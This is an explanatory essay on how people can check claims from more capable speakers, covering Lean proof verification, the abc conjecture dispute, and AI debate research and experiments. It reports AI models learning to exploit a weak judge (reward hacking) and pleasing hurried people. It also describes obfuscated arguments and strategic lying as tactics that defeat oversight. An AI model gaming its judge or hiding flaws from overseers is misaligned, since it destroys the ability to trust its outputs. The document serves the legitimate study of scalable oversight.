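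A bug in a single kernel could let a false proof through. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a kernel bug that briefly allowed a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture to pass in the summer of 2026. The organisations therefore ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one of these is unlikely to be present in another. The organisations also worked from an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

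### What Lean leaves to people

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement means what the speaker claims in ordinary language. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. If a shop's income and costs are written as natural numbers, someone could therefore give a valid proof that income minus costs is never below zero, even for a shop that loses money. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to make sure the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

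The wording matters in the Navier–Stokes case. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth outside force pushes it. The Clay Institute's official description allows such a force, so the proof addresses the official problem. But someone who heard only that "fluids can blow up" might wrongly think OpenAI had shown that this can happen without an outside force.

A listener is safer when someone other than the speaker wrote the formal statement in advance. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. (On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance before it will consider paying the prize.)

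People also have to check what a proof assumes. Lean lets authors add their own axioms and mark unfinished steps with a placeholder, so a file can run without errors and prove nothing. In a discussion archived by the Lean community, an amateur who had posted a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis admitted treating his first version "more like a sketch", then announced a rebuilt version without axioms or placeholders. A listener who knows no mathematics can have a computer list the axioms a proof uses, and Sutherland's record for Alpöge's proof shows only Lean's three standard ones.

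Even a correct formal proof of the right statement may not support the written argument that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

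They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a singularity can form, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check that step.

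Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. The mathematician who ran the list had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of any solutions. Lean would have accepted correct proofs of all ten, whether or not the solutions were already known.

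### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Before AI systems produced proofs that people couldn't follow, a human mathematician offered one for the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers. For 3 + 4 = 7, the product is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42, much larger than c. For 5 + 27 = 32, it is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, slightly smaller than c. The conjecture is that c rarely exceeds the product by much. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, however close to 1, only finitely many cases have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

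In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. His argument relies on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed largely alone over many years. Few mathematicians could follow the theory, and some who tried for years gave up.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki for a week of discussions. They concentrated on one decisive step, Corollary 3.12. The theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares them. Scholze and Stix argued that once the copies are matched up consistently, the inequality that the proof needs no longer follows. Mochizuki replied that they had treated copies as identical when those copies have to stay distinct, and had therefore refuted a simplified theory that wasn't his.

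Checking one part of a proof can be enough to refute it, because a proof fails if any necessary step fails. If one of Ramanujan's formulas was false, the others could still be true. Scholze and Stix therefore didn't need to understand all of Mochizuki's work to have a case against it, but they did need to understand the step they rejected, and Mochizuki says they didn't. An outsider can't settle that by reading the exchange, since each side can explain why the other disagrees.

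Other signs favour the critics. *Latest on abc*, a blog post on the announcement of the proof's publication, points out that Mochizuki is chief editor of the journal that published it. The post quotes the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to verify the proof, as saying that opinion in the field had hardly changed since 2018. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported in August 2026 that the deadlock continued and most experts still regarded the conjecture as open.

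In 2020 Scholze also asked the Lean community to formally verify one of his own proofs, because he knew of nobody else who understood the area well enough to be sure of it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed it after half a year. According to Buzzard (2025), that half-year covered only an eight-page proof of a concrete statement. Scholze's paper had needed fewer than ten lines to get from that statement to the theorem he wanted, and formalising those lines took more than another year. Short passages that experts find obvious can take a great deal of work to verify, and Mochizuki's critics had complained about such a passage in his proof.

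Mochizuki has welcomed the idea of putting his theory into Lean, but no formal proof had ended the dispute by the time of Spektrum's report. Some of the surrounding mathematics is now available in Lean. In November 2026, UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reported that AI agents had translated 7,654 pages of a standard reference work, much of it on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The work doesn't include Mochizuki's theory.

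The conjecture is easy to state in Lean because it needs only whole numbers, primes and powers. A valid formal proof would therefore show that it is true, even if nobody understood the theory behind the proof. It might not show that Mochizuki's proof is right, though, because an AI system could reach the theorem by another route, as the model did with the faulty factorisation. We would learn less from a failed attempt to formalise his proof, because the proof might be wrong or nobody might have managed to translate it.

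### Teaching as a test

Listeners can also ask a more capable speaker to teach them something and then test whether they have become better at a task. This is more reliable than asking whether they feel they understand, because that feeling can mislead, and it is harder to improve someone's measured performance with nonsense. Being able to explain the speaker's work is also evidence of understanding. After OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an old conjecture in geometry, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, which is good evidence that people understood it.

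Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Their teacher was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so they looked for concepts in its internal calculations, as patterns of activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from those it rejected.

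Researchers who extracted concepts from AlphaZero kept only those that were teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. A concept counted as novel if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between humans.

They then worked with four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no explanation in words, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's choice more often than before, with gains of 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

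These results are encouraging but not strong. Each test had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain was a single extra correct answer. No comparison group practised on similar positions without AlphaZero's lines. The grandmasters may also have learned something simpler than the concepts, such as that the right answer in this study was often a strange-looking move.

Even with a larger sample, the test would depend on already knowing that AlphaZero's moves are good. In chess, people know this because AlphaZero wins, and students can check whether a lesson helped by playing more games. In a field without such results, students who come to agree with their teacher more often may only have learned to share the teacher's errors. The first filter also discards all concepts that a weaker program can't learn, which may include some of AlphaZero's deepest ideas.

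## Setting rival speakers against each other

A listener who can't find the mistake in an argument may still recognise it once someone points to it. So another way to test a capable speaker is to bring in a second one and reward each for exposing the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. In one of their examples, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether AlphaZero has recommended a good move. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, the first can reply, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

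In a debate over an ordinary question, two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks one winner, based on which system said the most true and useful things. Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can understand both. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

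The judge sees only the line of argument the speakers dispute most, so a short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her split the total, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and she has to split that too. After at most seven splits, she has to claim that one particular number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can divide 91 by 7. For the primes up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

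In theory, debates of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE. A single prover can handle the same set of questions if the verifier uses randomness. The judge in a debate doesn't need randomness, because Bob knows where to look for errors.

### Is lying harder than exposing a lie?

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a game in which two people can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Each may reveal a single pixel. Alice marks a thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits both the picture and his first lie, and sooner or later Alice can reveal a pixel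 that proves him wrong. The researchers played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a software test in which a judge program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. When it chose among all ten in the debate as well, it was right 74.4% of the time, still clearly better than with random pixels.

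In both games, the speakers could show the judge a pixel that nobody could fake. Many disputes have no such evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving algebraic equations with deciding which of two immigration policies is better for society. On the policy question, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

In a debate, each speaker has a reason to point out the other's false claims. Nobody had such a reason in the conversations where Hackenburg and colleagues found that people hardly noticed an AI system's false claims. But the listener to a debate still has to decide whose rebuttal to believe, and Goldman treated an unanswered rebuttal as only a modest sign of who knows more.

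### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could expose Alice's miscount of the primes only because he knew which half of her count was wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that in tests with human speakers and judges, a dishonest speaker could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution.

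*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, which is impractical at this length. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either.

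Here Bob could tell the judge about the quick test, but in a long argument about economics he may have only a well-founded suspicion that something is wrong. If he has to challenge one of 100 steps at random, he will almost certainly miss the false one, so an argument that survives his challenge gives the judge little evidence that it is sound. The judge could instead believe Bob whenever he insists there is a mistake somewhere, but then a dishonest Bob could defeat any sound argument by insisting the same thing.

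Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to escape this dilemma by giving the two speakers different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller claims that together would establish it.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of the smaller claims is to be true. He doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
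4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

Alice scores points if Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if they are wrong in the other direction. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts and neither of them knows which part is false. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it. But if her claim is true and she understands all its parts, she can pick one that Bob doubts too much and show the judge that it holds.

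Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can always come out ahead under two conditions. She must know the right answer to every smaller claim she relies on, and her argument must be stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small doubts about its parts produce only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

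where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. Someone would have to overturn 100 of the 400, or a quarter, to destroy the majority. This gives a ρ of 4, so if each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of failing. An argument that splits into 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100. Bob can defeat it by doubting every step by just 1%, even if it is correct.

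The procedure therefore rejects true claims that the prover can't support with a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, but some insights may be among the rejected claims. They also show that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. These theorems assume idealised speakers, and even experts can get such theorems wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of its authors later found and corrected.

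### What happened when people judged debates

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The speaker argues for the wrong answer half the time. Most experiments tell each debater which answer to defend, whereas Irving and colleagues, in the original proposal, wanted debaters to choose their own answers so that nobody would have to lie.

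An early study by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reported that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this worked with skilled human debaters but not with the AI model GPT-4.

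*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2024 studies that help to explain the pattern. Khan and colleagues gave AI debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped weaker judges find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues also tried questions on which the debaters had no private information, and there debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A speaker whose only advantage is better reasoning has nothing as simple to show the judge as a quote from a hidden text or Alice's pixel.

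In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, whether specific claims about the disease were true. The speakers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

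Most of the advantage came from judges with mainstream views. The table shows how often these judges changed their answers, calculated from the transition rates that Rahman and colleagues report.

| | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Consultancy | 36% | 42% |

Debate mainly kept these judges from being talked out of correct answers, and hardly affected how often they corrected a mistake. This makes sense if a rival mainly helps by answering a misleading case before it persuades the judge. Among the sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

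Consultancy also left people with too much confidence. Rahman and colleagues scored the judges' stated confidence by its average squared error, so lower is better. Judges who heard a debate scored 0.231, and those who heard a consultant scored 0.335. A judge who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft and the risks of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people across five conditions, so only some judged an ordinary debate. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments by the model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The last two rows of the table show group decisions, which the researchers formed afterwards by combining individual answers.

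| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic, and those in the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. This gave them more mistakes to correct than the consultancy group had. The percentages imply that 53 of the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate ended up with the right answer. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Chance could also explain the final 8.9-point gap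 between debate and consultancy.

Voting and confidence look more promising. In a study by Carro and colleagues, 75% of the judgments that people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct, but these were little more than a quarter of all the judgments. Discussing the debate in a group didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and no outside experts checked them, so some of the "correct" answers may be debatable.

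Debate had mixed results with AI judges on the same topics. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably knew most of the answers already and had little to gain. Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments, but many of the people whom debate helped presumably couldn't follow them either.

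Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than these figures suggest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton and colleagues, describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model worked alone, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to please hurried people. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But the critic could also learn to exploit the judge, and the researchers had to constrain both the model and the critic to keep the training balanced.

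### Two games of Deception Chess

A few chess players tried a version of the problem in which the listener has to act on the advice. In *Deception Chess*, a weak player gets advice from three stronger players while facing a computer opponent that would normally beat him. One adviser wants him to win and the other two want him to lose, but he doesn't know which is which.

In the first game, the weak player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. The organiser rated the computer he played against at 1200 to 1300. By the usual rating formula, a player at Alex's level would expect to score about one point in eleven games against it. Alex won, but when he had to say which adviser was honest, he gave a 70% probability to one of the liars.

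Alex had concentrated more on judging the moves than on judging the advisers. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself, and he avoided risky positions even when several advisers recommended them. This caution also led to a missed opportunity, when the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame and everyone found the idea too suspicious to follow.

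The liars also made mistakes. One of them planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer's position collapsed first. Earlier, he had argued against a queen move he thought was excellent by making up a risk that the queen would get trapped. Analysis after the game showed that the risk was real, so his lie had saved Alex from a possible disaster.

The gap in skill was wider in the second game, where a player new to chess had advisers rated about 1900. He lost. Short of time, he made a capture that one of the liars recommended, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. Yet he judged his advisers better than the first player, who won despite misjudging his. He was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture was lying, and he identified the second liar once he learned that there were two.

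The organiser completed only these two games. One win and one loss are too few results to show how a wider gap in skill affects the listener, especially since the second player had trouble with chess notation and at first thought there was only one liar. Nobody measured how the players would have done without advice, or with three honest advisers. The first game illustrates that a listener can benefit from advice without knowing whom to trust, at least when he can partly judge the options himself and the liars have to give useful advice most of the time to avoid detection.

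### Advisers who lie only when nobody is listening

Competition can even reward lying. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (*Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, 2021) studied two advisers competing for a client. In each of 20 rounds, the client chose which adviser's recommendation would decide a bet on black or white. Both advisers then saw the same evidence about which colour was likelier to win, and each recommended a colour. The client saw both recommendations and then learned the result.

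One adviser always reported the evidence honestly. The other was honest when the client had chosen him. When the client had chosen his rival and the evidence was weak, he recommended the opposite colour with moderate confidence. (Both were computer programs.)

To see why this works, suppose the evidence gives black a 55% chance of winning, and the client is following the honest adviser, who says so. If the ignored adviser agrees, the client has no reason to switch, whatever happens. If the ignored adviser says white, there is a 45% chance that white wins and he looks like the better adviser. Once the client switches to him, he tells the truth, so the two advisers agree in every later round and the honest one never gets a similar chance to win the client back.

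Kurvers and colleagues modelled the client's trust with weights that add up to 1. After each round in which the advisers differ, adviser 1's weight w₁ becomes

w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

where c is the probability each adviser gave to the colour that won. Suppose the honest adviser starts with a weight of 0.6, and his rival gives white a 70% chance. If white wins, the honest adviser's weight falls to about 0.38 and he loses the client. If black wins, it rises to about 0.83, but he already had the client, so his rival has lost little by trying.

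In seven studies with 802 participants, people behaved much as the model predicts. Clients increasingly favoured the strategic adviser over the 20 rounds, and the trend was statistically significant in six of the studies. The effect was strongest when the evidence was weakest. Groups of five who voted and pairs who discussed their choice also came to prefer him, although his recommendations were never more likely to be right than the honest adviser's.

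A patient client could catch the contrarian by recording how the ignored adviser's advice turned out. But when the evidence favours one colour by 55% to 45%, the client would need about 400 disagreements to tell the two advisers apart with reasonable confidence. The clients also couldn't ask for reasons. A judge in a debate could make the contrarian explain why he expected white, but this would help only if the judge could tell a good explanation from an invented one.

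### When both speakers, or the judge, are wrong

A rival can expose a mistake only if he knows or suspects it is wrong. If two speakers share a false belief and may choose their own answers, both will give the same false answer and have nothing to debate. For the same reason, agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence.

Telling one of the speakers to defend the opposite answer lets the listener hear a case for the truth, but that case may be weaker than the case for the error. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured what four AI models believed about 145 moral and other contentious questions, then had them debate in front of an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If this also holds for factual questions, two speakers who share an error will argue for it better than for the truth. However,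 when another model compared the written arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs more highly. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second, so a listener should have both sides write their statements at the same time, or hear the debate in both orders.

It is hard to find a rival who is both equally capable and independent. If one speaker is much stronger, he may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using the same model for both sides, which makes them equally strong but also likely to share misconceptions. Two different models may share fewer misconceptions, but if one is stronger, it may win even when it is wrong.

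Debate can also fail when the judge is systematically biased. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and that a debate could depend on a premise that both speakers accept but the judge rejects. Their experiment with digits shows how a skilful liar can exploit a bias. When the judge program saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. In debates, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because the liar exploited how easily a 5 could pass for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. A judge with a good average record can therefore do badly against a speaker who chooses the questions or arguments on which that judge is weakest.

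Adding judges, like adding experts, doesn't correct a bias they all share. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of judges from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the judges discussed a debate, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.
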